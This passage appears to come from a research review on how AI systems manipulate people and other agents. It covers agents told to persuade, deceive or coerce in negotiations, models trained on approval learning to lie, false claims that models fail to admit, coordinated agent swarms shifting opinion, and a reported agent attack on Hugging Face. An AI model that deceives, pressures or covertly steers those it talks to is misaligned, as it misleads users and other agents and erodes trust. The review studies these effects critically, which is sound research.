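Some models resist an assigned goal. One of the 15 customer-service models, GPT-6.1-sol, pushed the company's option, a voucher, in at most 2.1% of replies under every set of instructions. Safety training may be the reason, but Jiang and colleagues compared already trained models and did not vary their training, so their experiment can't show whether it is. This restraint also has a drawback for the company, because a model that almost never pushes the voucher won't make an honest case for it either.

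Training a model on users' approval can also weaken the effects of earlier safety training. The model that learned to lie about bookings had been through safety training, but a few rounds of feedback undid much of its effect. Developers therefore can't assume that test results from before this kind of training still hold afterwards.

Reputation can make honesty the better strategy if the objective covers a long enough period. Suppose the fire alarm gets 34 households to cut back on the first evening, but they discover the lie and only 20 respond to any message after that. The honest forecast gets 26 every evening. Over two evenings the alarm still produces more cutbacks, 54 against 52, but over three it produces fewer, 74 against 78. Carroll and colleagues describe the same tradeoff in clickbait, which gains clicks now but loses trust later. They note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's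 reasons for exploring longer horizons in its recommender system.

A longer horizon doesn't always help, because it also gives a system more time to benefit from changing someone, as it did with Bob. Whether it helps depends largely on whether the target later regrets the influence and can trace it to the system. In the training on simulated users, the scored conversations lasted only one or two turns, so a loss of trust the next week could not affect the score.

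In the sustainability game, agents broke fewer promises of peace when they could see a record of how often their neighbours' announcements had been true. But their overall rate of false announcements hardly changed, even though the record covered all announcements. Outside a game, there is often no such record. A traveller will find out at the airport that the assistant lied about a booking, but if it talks them out of the trip, they may never learn that the booking tool failed.

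## One language-model agent influencing another

Training or an assigned goal can lead a model to try manipulation, but whether the attempt works depends on the agent that reads the message. Smith and colleagues tested this on pairs of language-model agents, in which one agent, the influencer, tried to get something from the other, the target. They instructed the influencer to persuade, deceive or coerce the target or, in the baseline runs, to follow the ordinary process. They kept the target's instructions the same throughout, so differences in outcome come from how they set up the influencer.

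In most of the tasks, six recent models played the influencer. The targets were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma 4 31B, which are small or mid-sized models, so the results may not hold for larger ones. In three tasks where the target reviewed the influencer's work, every influencer model turned some rejections into approvals, and deception had the largest effect overall. In the other two tasks, the agents were equals. One of these, a negotiation over a meeting time, closely resembles the problem this literature studies, because both agents appear to be cooperating throughout.

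### Negotiating a meeting

Two assistants arrange a one-hour meeting between their team leads, with eight possible hours to choose from. Each assistant sees only its own lead's calendar. Each lead prefers one hour when the other is busy, and only one hour suits both. In one of the fifty pairs of calendars, the influencer's lead wants 11:00, when the target's lead is preparing for a supplier audit. The target's lead wants 13:00, when the influencer's lead has to decide on a campaign launch. Both are free at 09:00. The meeting goes ahead if the assistants select the same hour within twelve messages, a limit that neither is told.

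The influencer scores 1 for its lead's preferred hour, 0.5 for another hour when its lead is free, and 0 for an hour that clashes with an appointment or for no meeting. The table covers all runs in each condition. Its last column applies the same scoring to the target, for whom the influencer's preferred hour is always worth 0. The target's scores are upper limits, since some hours that suit the influencer's lead don't suit the target's.

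| Instruction | Influencer's preferred hour | Another free hour | No deal | Influencer's average score | Target's average score, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.7% | 96.8% | 0% | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Persuade | 36.3% | 28.7% | 34.9% | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Deceive | 69.7% | 16.9% | 13.4% | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| Coerce | 53.5% | 1.8% | 44.7% | 0.54 | 0.01 |

At baseline, the assistants nearly always found a compromise. When one assistant (the influencer) was instructed to persuade the other (the target), it got its preferred hour much more often, but about as many negotiations ended without a meeting as ended at that hour. On average, the influencer gained nothing, and the target lost most of what it would otherwise have had.

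In all 2,062 runs that ended without a meeting, the negotiations broke down because the influencer insisted on the preferred hour to the end. It had been instructed to do so unless something genuinely changed the situation. The outcome depended heavily on the target. When the influencer used persuasion, GPT-5.4 mini accepted the preferred hour in 62% of runs and Gemma in 47%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted it in about 1%. Sonnet offered a compromise in 94% of its runs. The influencer often turned it down, and 62% of those negotiations ended without a meeting.

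When the influencer was allowed to deceive, Sonnet gave up the hour in 53% of runs. The influencer had the same goal and the same instruction to hold out as in the persuasion runs, but it no longer had to tell the truth. Because nothing else changed, this is the cleanest comparison in the experiment, and the rise in success from 36.3% to 69.7% across all targets can be attributed to the permission to lie. The comparison between persuasion and the baseline is less clean because it mixes the effect of arguments with the effect of holding out. Separating them would require more runs in which the influencer insists on its hour without giving reasons.

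The coercion runs are even harder to compare, because the influencer could not concede or argue its case and a configuration mistake ended the runs after eight messages. Some of them might have reached a deal with four more messages.

If success meant only that the assistants arranged a meeting, 87% of the deceptive runs would count as successes. In most of them, the target's lead gave up an hour that was already taken, although a better one was available.

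### The effect of an instruction and the effect of an attempt

Influencers don't always follow their instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, made a threat in only 4 of its 2,240 coercion runs. Smith and colleagues therefore report two effects. They calculate the first by comparing all runs that had an instruction with the baseline, including runs where the influencer ignored the instruction. The second uses only runs in which the influencer tried the assigned method and broke none of the other rules.

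Suppose 100 influencers receive an instruction to threaten and 40 do. Those 40 succeed 30% of the time and the other 60 succeed at the baseline rate of 10%, so the overall success rate is 18%. The instruction has raised success by 8 percentage points, while the success rate among those that threatened is 20 points above the baseline. An operator who wants to predict the effect of deploying an agent with this instruction needs the 8-point figure. The 20-point figure is closer to a measure of how dangerous threats are once an agent is willing to make them.

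But the second number is a less trustworthy measure of cause and effect, because the experimenters decide which runs get an instruction, whereas the influencer decides during the conversation whether to make a threat. In the scheduling task, the instruction to coerce raised the influencer's average score by about 0.04, but runs that contained a threat scored 0.06 below the baseline. Threats may have put the targets off, or influencers may have mostly threatened targets that had already refused, in which case difficult negotiations led to the threats.

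Smith and colleagues calculate a third figure to get round this problem, by dividing the effect of the instruction by the increase in attempts it causes. The instruction to coerce raised the share of scheduling runs with a threat by 0.428, which gives

0.044 / 0.428 = 0.10

as the effect of a threat. This keeps the benefit of random assignment, but it assumes that the instruction affects the outcome *only* by producing threats. In the scheduling task that assumption fails, because runs without a threat did at least as well as runs with one. An influencer that could not concede had an advantage whether or not it threatened anyone.

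We also can't attribute the gain to the lies that the graders detected, because runs in which they found no false claim scored at least as far above the baseline as runs in which they found one. The graders ignored omissions and claims that nobody could check, and an influencer with permission to lie may well have used those too.

### Threats and false claims

In the reviewing tasks, targets usually recognised threats. When they rejected a request after a threat, they named the threat in 80% of cases and said in 77% that it was irrelevant to their assessment.

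A target can easily set a threat aside in this way because the threat doesn't change the facts. The target can still compare the request with the rules, and the threat is a separate part of the text that the rules don't mention. In one task, the rules even required the target to ignore organisational consequences. The target may also have had little reason to give in, since a bad report matters to an agent only if its goals include a good record.

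A false claim changes the premises from which the target reasons. Suppose the influencer in the example above falsely says that its lead has an appointment at 09:00, and the target can't see that lead's calendar. If the claim were true, no hour would suit both leads and one of them would have to move something, so giving up 11:00 would be a reasonable concession. Careful reasoning doesn't help the target, because its reasoning is already sound. Smith and colleagues conclude that an agent's resistance to open pressure is weak evidence of its resistance to deception.

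Targets may not be able to resist threats in every setting. In the scheduling task, Gemma accepted the influencer's preferred hour in 79% of coercion runs and GPT-5.4 mini in 73%. They had no written policy to rely on. But the influencer also never changed its preferred hour, so an assistant trying to schedule a meeting would eventually have to accept it, with or without threats.

The instruction to persuade forbade fabrication, yet 57% of the persuasion runs in the reviewing tasks contained a false claim, compared with 3.5% at baseline. After each run, Smith and colleagues asked the influencer whether it had said anything it believed to be false. In about a third of the persuasion runs with a false claim, it said that it had. The false claims in the other runs could be mistakes or lies it didn't admit, but the difference matters little to the target.

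The 57% figure depends on a language model's judgment of what counts as false. In an audit of 104 transcripts, 23% of the model's flags were wrong, and Smith and colleagues corrected for the main kinds of error. Human annotators then agreed with 85% of the false-claim flags they checked. Remaining mistakes could shift the figure somewhat, but they can't account for a gap that large. An operator who tells an agent to persuade honestly can't assume that it will. In these results, "persuasion" describes the instruction an agent received, not necessarily the content of its messages.

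Persuasion can still work between equals with little fabrication. In the shared research project, the influencer could redirect its colleague only by posting on a forum. When the influencer had a hidden objective to do so, the colleague changed direction more often, by 21 percentage points. The effect was small or undetectable for several influencer models and over 62 points when Claude Sonnet 4.6 faced a copy of itself. Smith and colleagues found that fabrication was rare in these runs. Much of the influence may have come from selection and emphasis, as it did with the coordinator that forwarded only the high sensor readings.

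### Agreement and the weight of other agents' answers

Some of this compliance probably comes from training on people's ratings, because people tend to rate a reply more highly when it agrees with them. This can make models sycophantic, meaning they go along with a user's mistaken beliefs. In the experiments of Smith and colleagues, each agent received the other's messages as user messages, so a habit of agreeing with users could easily carry over to other agents, though the experiments did not test this.

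An agent also has a good reason to take others' answers into account, because they are often evidence. Suppose a household agent's own data make it 70% sure that there will be no shortage tonight. Two neighbours' agents, each right 80% of the time, both report that there will be one. If their errors are independent, the odds against a shortage are

(0.7 / 0.3) × (0.2 / 0.8) × (0.2 / 0.8) = 0.15,

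and the agent should now put the chance of a shortage at about 87%. If the second neighbour merely repeats the first, one factor of 0.2 / 0.8 drops out and the chance is about 63%. If both repeat a coordinator that warns of a shortage every evening, the agent has learned nothing and should stay at 30%. The messages may look identical in all three cases.

*Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly a model can misjudge its peers' reliability. The study used Qwen 2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B, two very small models from 2024. In training, each problem came with answers from two peers, one always right and the other always wrong, and a record of five earlier rounds. The training rewarded a correct final answer.

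On a set of mathematics problems, the trained Qwen model got 73.0% right. When Zhou and colleagues gave it wrong answers from two peers, its accuracy fell to 5.4%, or four correct answers if the test had 74 problems, as the published percentages suggest. A copy trained without peers solved 64.9%, so the model could probably have solved many of the problems it missed if it had worked alone.

The training explains part of the collapse. During training, one peer was always right, so choosing between the two answers was a sound strategy, and the model had no chance to learn that both could be wrong. The result shows that rewarding correct answers can teach a small model to depend on its peers, but it is weaker evidence about larger models or models without this training.

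In one variation, the peers also showed their working, and accuracy with two wrong peers fell from 86.5% to 48.7%. This was a smaller drop, presumably because the model could check the working. In another, the peer with the perfect record gave the wrong answer while the unreliable one gave the right answer, and accuracy fell only from 73.0% to 62.2%. The model apparently paid little attention to the peers' records, which would have been its best guide when it couldn't judge the answers.

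Zhou and colleagues say these models lack "epistemic autonomy", which they test by observing what an agent does when everyone around it is wrong. This test is more direct than the exposure-based autonomy score of de Curtò and de Zarzà.

A confident agent can influence others without being right. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, three models discussed images of crops and could revise their diagnoses. Grok-4.20-Fast revised its own in only 1.3% of cases and was not among the more accurate models, but Qwen-VL cited Grok's reasoning for 324 changes of verdict. This is partly because, when one agent never changes its answer, the group can agree only by adopting that answer. The influencers that held out for their preferred hour had the same advantage.

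### One persuasive adversary in a debate

A single persuasive agent can undermine debate, which is meant to correct errors by exposing wrong answers to other agents' objections. Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026), in *When collaboration fails* (*Scientific Reports*), placed one adversary in a group of debating models. The adversary argued coherently and confidently for wrong conclusions, without the technical tricks attackers use to make a model break its instructions. It lowered the group's accuracy by 10–40% and raised agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%.

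Adding agents or rounds of debate did not reliably help. This makes sense if the honest agents all find the same argument convincing, because a majority vote only cancels out errors that agents make independently. Further rounds also give the adversary more chances to repeat the argument. *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (2024) had already reported that the number of agents or rounds made little difference in older models, where an adversary reduced the accuracy of individual group members by up to 30%.

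Kraidia and colleagues also found that two common ways of improving a model's answers could strengthen the attack. The model can generate several candidate answers and keep the best, or look up documents to support what it writes. Both methods could make a flawed argument seem more credible, and the documents did so even when they were of poor quality. Relying on citations gives an agent little protection unless it can check what the sources contain.

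### What accumulates in an agent's context

An agent's answers can also drift without a decisive argument or a false claim. A language model generates each reply from the text in its context, which includes its instructions, the conversation so far and anything it has read, so its answer to the same question can change as that text accumulates. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* by asking a model the same question before and after a task. They also tested behavior by asking which action the model would take or by having it choose between tools, where each choice implied a position.

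In the debates, two models argued for up to ten rounds about moral dilemmas and whether to answer potentially unsafe requests. In the reading task, a model read up to 80,000 words of political text and then answered survey questions on politics. The table shows how often answers and actions changed.

| Model | Stated belief after debate | Behavior after debate | Stated belief after reading | Behavior after reading |
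|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 6.7% | 15.6% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% | 23.3% |

These models are from 2025, and their successors may behave differently. The percentages count every changed answer, whatever the reason. In the questions about unsafe requests, one model was willing to help and the other refused, so a model that changed its mind may have accepted a good argument for refusing. Geng and colleagues note that Claude's refusals tended to persuade its partner that a request was harmful. A high percentage therefore shows that a model changes its answers easily, but a test of vigilance is needed to show whether it does so for good reasons. Some answers would probably change if someone simply asked twice,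 and a comparison group that read unrelated text would show how many.

Persuasion can change a model's stated beliefs and its actions by different amounts. When GPT-5's partner used information to persuade it, 72.7% of its stated beliefs changed but only 43.3% of its actions did. For Claude 4 Sonnet, 27.2% of stated beliefs and 37.8% of actions changed. A belief probe, a fixed question that tracks an agent's stated position, can therefore overstate the change in one model's behavior and understate it in another's. Stated beliefs mostly changed in the early rounds, while behavior kept changing as the conversation grew longer, so an evaluator who stopped once the answers had settled could miss part of the effect.

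After the reading task, Geng and colleagues tried to find the passages responsible for the shift. They blanked out up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each survey question, but this made no consistent difference. They conclude that the framing of the whole text matters more than particular facts in it. Their method for finding related sentences was fairly crude, and the test covered only six texts and ten questions. If they are right, checking each claim in a long exchange would miss some of what influences an agent.

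Geng and colleagues measured the shifts immediately and did not test how long they last. In principle, a text influences a language-model agent for as long as the text, or the agent's notes on it, remains in the model's input. In de Curtò and de Zarzà's simulation, by contrast, exposure fades by a fixed share at every step. A household agent that keeps its old messages could still be reading July's false fire alarms in September. Its operator can remove them by clearing the agent's memory, but this also erases what the agent learned from honest forecasts, and any neighbours it has already warned will still have the warning.

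## How influence spreads through a network of agents

When a household agent believes the coordinator's false fire alarm and warns its neighbours, the coordinator influences agents it never wrote to. How far the alarm spreads depends on which agents read each other's messages and how much weight each agent gives to what it reads. Statisticians and sociologists modelled this process long before language models existed, and their equations are still a useful starting point.

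### Averaging models of opinion

Morris DeGroot published the simplest model in 1974. Each agent has an opinion, here a number from 0 to 1. In every round, it replaces that opinion with a weighted average of its own opinion and the opinions of the agents it listens to. The weights add up to 1.

Suppose a persuader stays at 1 whatever happens and a target starts at 0. If the target puts a weight of 0.1 on the persuader and 0.9 on its own current view, its next opinion is

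x(t+1) = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × x(t).

The gap between the target and the persuader shrinks by a tenth each round. After ten rounds the target is at 1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65, and it eventually approaches 1. A smaller weight on the persuader would only delay this.

In 1990, Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen extended the averaging model so that each agent also gives some weight to its first opinion. Suppose the persuader's opinion stays at 1 and the target's first opinion was 0. The target gives a weight of 0.1 to the persuader's opinion, 0.7 to its current opinion and 0.2 to its first opinion. Its opinion x settles where x = 0.1 + 0.7x, which is 0.1 / 0.3, or about 0.33, however long the persuader keeps going.

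The two models differ even more when influence passes through other agents. Suppose a second target listens to the first with the same weights and never hears the persuader. In DeGroot's model, the second target's opinion is at 0.26 after ten rounds and eventually reaches 1 as well. In the model where agents stay attached to their initial opinions, it settles at a third of the first target's 0.33, or 0.11, and a third target in the chain would settle at 0.04.

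A second persuader, fixed at 0, also changes the result. If the target gives each persuader a weight of 0.1 and its own current view a weight of 0.8, its view moves smoothly to 0.5 and stays there.

### Whether language models behave like this

Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, tested how well such equations describe agents that read and write text. They had groups of thirty agents argue about climate change, vaccines or gun control, scored the opinion in each post from −1 to 1, and fitted eight mathematical models to the scores. All the agents in a group ran the same language model, from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 or Gemma 3 family.

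Attachment to a first opinion explained almost nothing, with a fitted weight of at most 0.04, even though the prompts kept reminding each agent of its assigned stance. A pull towards a single opinion shared by the whole group explained far more, and adding it reduced the error in predicting the group's average opinion by up to 88%. This shared opinion depended on the language model and the topic. It may come from training, but Probine and colleagues say it could also reflect the prompts or the method of measuring opinions.

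The fitted weights also imply how much an agent's neighbours matter in the long run. If all the neighbours switch from −1 to 1, the agent's final opinion changes by

2 × (weight on neighbours) / (1 − weight on its own current view).

On gun control, this value is about 0.02 for Llama 3.1 and 0.97 for Gemma 3, so the same persuader could fail completely in one population and do well in another that differs only in its language model.

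Agents that ignore their neighbours are hard to manipulate through the network, but they aren't independent in a useful sense. If forty household agents all drift to the same built-in opinion, their neighbourhood gets only one view from them.

### One persuader or two

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) reports 4,400 runs in which one or two agents tried to persuade the rest. The runs used five networks of 18 to 42 agents, based on who followed whom on Twitter, and 55 policy statements, such as a ban on selling new petrol cars by 2035. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are no longer the newest models. The most-followed agent argued for the statement, and in half the runs a second agent argued against it.

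The agents posted, commented, reposted and liked for ten rounds. After each round, the researchers asked every target how much it agreed with the statement and converted the model's probabilities for seven possible answers into a belief score between 0 and 1. The table shows the share of targets whose score rose by at least 0.10, as a range across the four models.

| | Densest network | Four sparser networks |
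|---|---|---|
| One persuader | 22–52% | 69–83% |
| Two persuaders | 49–68% | 37–55% |

The densest network contained 65% of possible links, compared with 10–26% in the others. The researchers conclude that density weakens a lone persuader, whose posts get lost among everyone else's, but helps the supporter of the statement when there is an opponent.

Differences in starting beliefs are a simpler explanation. Each target's starting belief was set by its closeness to the persuaders in the network. With one persuader, nearly all targets in the dense network started out agreeing somewhat or strongly, so they had little room to rise by another 0.10. With two persuaders, starting beliefs centred on 0.5, so targets had room to rise. Repeating the runs with the same starting beliefs in every network, and with more than one dense network, would show whether density itself has any effect.

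### Direct and relayed influence

The researchers logged which posts each target saw and estimated how its belief changed with each additional exposure. With two persuaders, each direct post from the supporter was associated with a rise of 0.0025 to 0.0055, depending on the model, and each direct post from the opponent with a fall of 0.0037 to 0.0069. A target saw about fifty direct posts from each side over ten rounds, so these changes add up to a rise of 0.16 to 0.26 and a fall of 0.22 to 0.32.

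Targets also relayed the persuaders' positions by reposting, quoting or rewording them. Relayed posts from the opponent's side accounted for a total fall of only 0.015–0.053, although with Gemini 2.5 Pro a single relayed post had about as much effect as a direct one. The relayed effect lost statistical significance when the researchers controlled for network and topic, but regained it when they also controlled for the target's previous belief. Most of the influence measured was direct, although the paper's title says that cascades drive persuasion. Relaying still matters for oversight because the agents that did it had no instructions to persuade anyone.

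With a single persuader, the number of exposures barely predicted movement. No estimate was larger than 0.0009, and the direction varied between models. Yet most targets in the sparser networks moved towards the persuader. Perhaps the first few posts were enough and later ones added nothing, or the targets may have moved each other, since none of them started out disagreeing with the statement in these runs. The study didn't include runs without a persuader, which could separate these explanations.

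Even the clearer results with two persuaders don't establish cause and effect, because the researchers didn't assign exposures at random. A target that is already moving toward one side may follow that side's persuader and then see more of its posts. Hiding a random selection of posts from each target would deal with this problem.

A small side experiment of 32 runs comes closer to a causal test. The researchers reversed the statement without changing the network or the persuaders' positions in it. Beliefs then moved in the opposite direction in three of four combinations of model and set-up. This suggests that the content of the argument mattered, not only the persuaders' positions.

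### What an opposing persuader changes

In the averaging model, two equally strong persuaders bring a target to 0.5 and hold it there. In the experiment, average beliefs with two persuaders did end up near the opinion each model gave without discussion, but individual targets often went back and forth. With GPT-4o, 57.8% of targets started near neutral and then changed direction at least twice, about three times the share with a single persuader. The share that ended up opposed to the statement rose from 4.5% with one persuader to 25.5% with two.

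Part of that threefold increase comes from the setup, because more targets started near neutral when there were two persuaders. A target could also count as oscillating with just two reversals and changes totaling 0.10 over ten rounds, which noise in the probe might produce.

If the oscillation is real, it matters most when agents have to act at a fixed time. A household agent that hears from both an honest coordinator and an alarmist might hold a balanced view on average but still turn off the air conditioning at six because it has just read the alarm. An honest opponent therefore reduces one-sided influence but doesn't ensure that each decision is sound.

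The targets rarely said that they had changed their minds. They stated a reversal in only 0.18% of their messages, a hardening of their position in 0.11%, and a softening in 12.4%. Someone who read only the messages would have missed much of the change in their positions that the probe recorded.

In the second and third rounds, 94% of targets' messages used at least one persuasion technique that a persuader had already used. But the researchers sorted techniques into only six types, and persuaders used some of these in most of their messages, so much of the overlap could be coincidence.

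### How a committed minority overturns a convention

In DeGroot's model, one agent that never changes its opinion can eventually persuade everyone who listens to it. Conventions are harder to change, because an agent that switches alone fails to match its partners. Researchers study this with the naming game, in which agents meet in pairs and try to choose the same word. Each agent guesses from earlier meetings what its next partner will choose.

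Suppose a large population of household agents has settled on ten o'clock as the time to start charging cars, while a committed minority always chooses eleven. Every other agent remembers its last three partners and copies the majority. If a share *p* of all choices are "eleven", the chance that at least two of three partners chose it is 3*p*² − 2*p*³. With a committed minority of size *c*, the share choosing eleven in the next round is

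c + (1 − c)(3p² − 2p³).

With a committed minority of 10%, the share of agents choosing eleven levels off at about 17%, but with 12% everyone eventually switches. The threshold is exactly one ninth, or about 11%. Below it, too few agents meet two committed partners out of three in a row, whereas above it each convert makes the next conversion more likely. The threshold depends on how many partners agents remember, rising to about 17% if they remember five instead of three.

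Estimates of how large a minority must be to tip a human population vary too. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery et al., 2024) cites controlled experiments that support a threshold of 25%, estimates of 30–40% for gender conventions in corporate leadership, and cases where 0.3% of a population was enough. Ashery and colleagues had language models play the naming game, and *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) cites their work as evidence that populations of such agents can also tip.

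A committed minority can change a group's convention without manipulating anyone. Reform movements do this openly, and an agent that switches to match its partners has a good reason to switch. But the minority's persistence doesn't make its convention better. Eleven o'clock could overload the line just as badly as ten. The mechanism also works equally well if the committed agents are all accounts of one operator, in which case the others are adjusting to a single actor they mistake for a group.

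### Many accounts and one operator

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn in *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (2025; published in *Science* in 2026) that a single operator could run thousands of accounts using language models. Older networks of automated accounts repeated one script, so platforms could find them by their similar behavior. Accounts that run on language models can each have their own personality, vocabulary and posting times, and can change their arguments in response to what works. People often judge an opinion by how many others seem to share it, so the accounts can influence them by appearing to agree independently.

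Like the household agent whose neighbours all repeated one coordinator, an agent that reads many accounts can mistake one source for several, and the resulting error can be enormous. If ten independent accounts, each right 80% of the time, report a shortage tonight, they multiply the odds of a shortage by 4^10, or more than a million. But the reports are no evidence of a shortage if one operator runs all ten accounts and would report one every night.

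Now suppose an agent thinks there is a 10% chance that one operator is behind all ten. The reports should then multiply the odds by only

(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8^10) / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2^10) = 2.0.

A single report that the agent knows to be independent would multiply the odds by 4. A modest suspicion therefore makes ten reports weaker evidence than that one, even when all ten come from honest neighbours who checked their meters. Schroeder and colleagues expect a similar loss of trust among people, and point out that some operators may welcome being caught because exposure spreads doubt.

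Their article argues for policies and doesn't test whether such swarms work. It notes that in Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers found no measurable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute that failure to costly human labour and crude messages, both of which language models could change. That is plausible, but cheaper and better messages would still have to reach people who don't already agree.

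### Coordinated agents in simulated populations

In *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) simulated an influence campaign. They placed 80 coordinated agents among 200 people simulated by language models, with profiles based on Reddit users. For fifty rounds, the coordinated agents argued against the view that most of the population held at the start.

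| Topic | Position the coordinated agents argued for | Final share without them | Final share with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalism | Against | 2.0% | 35.2% |
| Brexit | In favour | 8.0% | 29.5% |
| Abortion | Against | 7.5% | 20.0% |
| Feminism | Against | 0.0% | 0.5% |

He and colleagues summarize the effect as 12.5 to 33.2 percentage points, a range that excludes the result for feminism. They suggest that the campaign worked best where consensus was weak. But without the coordinated agents, 89.4% of the simulated people ended up in favour of capitalism and 79.5% in favour of feminism, so by that measure consensus was stronger on capitalism. Given what Probine and colleagues found, the language model's own leanings on each topic might explain the pattern better, but this experiment can't separate their effect from that of the profiles.

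How much of the population sees the messages, and how often, seems to matter more than how many accounts send them. In further runs on abortion, 5 or 20 coordinated agents had no detectable effect but 40 did, which resembles the threshold for a committed minority. However, the effect of the 80 agents nearly disappeared when they posted only every eighth round. In a smaller population of 50, a single agent whose posts everyone could see raised the share against abortion from 10.4% to 42.9%. A platform that counted only suspicious accounts could therefore miss one very visible influencer.

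He and colleagues also withdrew the coordinated agents partway through. The final share against abortion was 1 point higher than without a campaign when they withdrew the agents at round 10, and 5.5 points higher when they withdrew them at round 30. They conclude that beliefs become self-sustaining after enough exposure. But every run ended at round 50, so the effect had 40 rounds to fade in the first case and only 20 in the second. To test persistence, they would have to wait equally long after each withdrawal.

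An operator can choose the number of agents, their timing and their style, which is the reason given for calling collective beliefs "programmable". But the same settings moved opinion by 33 points on one topic and by half a point on another, so they are a poor basis for predicting the result of a campaign on a new topic.

An influencer may also want to divide a population instead of winning it over. *Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Shirzadi and Zehmakan, 2026) turned two, four or six agents in a network into manipulators. Each manipulator started at the extreme of the side it already leaned towards and posted more often than before. More manipulators produced more polarization. Their effect was largest when they were spread across communities on both sides, and smaller when they were the agents with the most connections. In the cooperation simulations,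 targeting the most connected agents worked best, so the best place for an influencer depends on whether it wants agreement or division.

The size of the effect is harder to interpret because Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues measure polarization as the variance of all agents' opinions, including the manipulators' own. Suppose 100 agents have opinions between −1 and 1, with an average of 0 and a variance of 0.10. Fixing the opinions of three typical agents at 1 and three others at −1 raises the variance to about 0.15 before any agent reads a post.

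Including the manipulators in the calculation also affects the finding that countermeasures such as neutral moderators and more varied feeds generally didn't bring polarization back to its original level. For polarization to return to 0.10 in the example, the other 94 agents would need a variance of about 0.04, far less than they had at the start. Leaving the manipulators out would show how much they had changed everyone else.

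### Agent-only platforms

Evidence from outside the laboratory comes mainly from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that people are meant only to observe. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) summarizes several early studies of it. Williams and Ferdinand found that active agents became almost completely connected within a day but reciprocated attention far less than people do on Reddit or Bluesky. Zhang and colleagues judged the interactions shallow, even where agents seemed to be founding governments or religions. Mukherjee and colleagues found that coordinated activity came in bursts.

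Agents may therefore have many connections but little influence on one another. In the averaging models, a link with a weight close to zero transmits almost no influence, and agents that mostly broadcast may give one another's posts very little weight.

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) looked for agents that others recognised as influential. The researchers published 45 posts on Moltbook asking for the most influential users or the most notable posts. Only 15 received any comments, and only one received comments with valid references to other accounts or posts. The researchers conclude that the agents had no shared leaders. The lack of replies is weak evidence for this, since few agents may have seen the questions. An agent can also change its position because of a post without being able to name the author, just as the targets in the Twitter-based networks seldom mentioned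 that their views had changed.

Some of the behavior observed in these studies may also have come from people rather than agents. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tries to separate human influence from the agents' own behavior, and cites a report that an exposed database let anyone take control of any agent on the site. A burst of similar posts could come from agents that persuaded one another or from one person with many accounts.

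Agents have also joined a shared action outside social networks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents that had been exchanging messages took part in the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Agents that run on the same model and have the same task may also reach the same decision separately, so to show that some agents persuaded others, investigators need to know what each one intended before it read the others' messages.

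## Effects on people's beliefs and choices

People may respond to influence differently from language-model agents. They forget, can lose interest and close the chat, and live with the results of their decisions. In a Google DeepMind study of harmful manipulation, Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 participants. Each experiment covered one country (the UK, the US or India) and one domain (public policy, finance or health).

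### Nine experiments with a hidden goal

Depending on the domain, participants first recorded on a scale from 0 to 100 how strongly they supported a policy, how they would divide an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or which of two food supplements they preferred. About a third of them then read information cards. The rest chatted for at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving their opinion to one side. It was instructed either to use manipulative techniques ("explicit steering") or not to deceive anyone ("non-explicit steering").

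The cards also favoured one side, so every group was exposed to some influence. The comparison therefore shows what a conversation adds to one-sided reading material.

Afterwards, participants recorded their opinion again and decided whether to give up or risk some of their bonus pay. They could donate it to a campaign group, stake it on the investments they had chosen, or exchange it for a trial of the supplement. The researchers explained at the end that the groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious.

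The percentages below are calculated from the study's published counts. Participants "changed sides" if they started on the side opposite the promoted one and crossed the midpoint of the scale. They "moved further" if they started neutral or on the promoted side and covered at least half the remaining distance to the promoted end.

| Domain and outcome | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
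|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: moved further | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: donated money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: moved further | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: staked money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: moved further | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: gave up money | 10% | 10% | 11% |

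In policy and finance, both kinds of conversation changed beliefs more than reading cards did. The effect on how participants used money was statistically significant only in finance. In the policy experiments, participants were more willing to sign a petition after a conversation (39–40%) than after reading cards (34%), but the small rise in donations could be due to chance.

Akbulut and colleagues report these results as odds ratios, which can make the differences sound larger than they are. In finance, the share of people who changed sides rose from 35% to 62% under non-explicit steering, which is less than double, but the odds ratio is 3.05.

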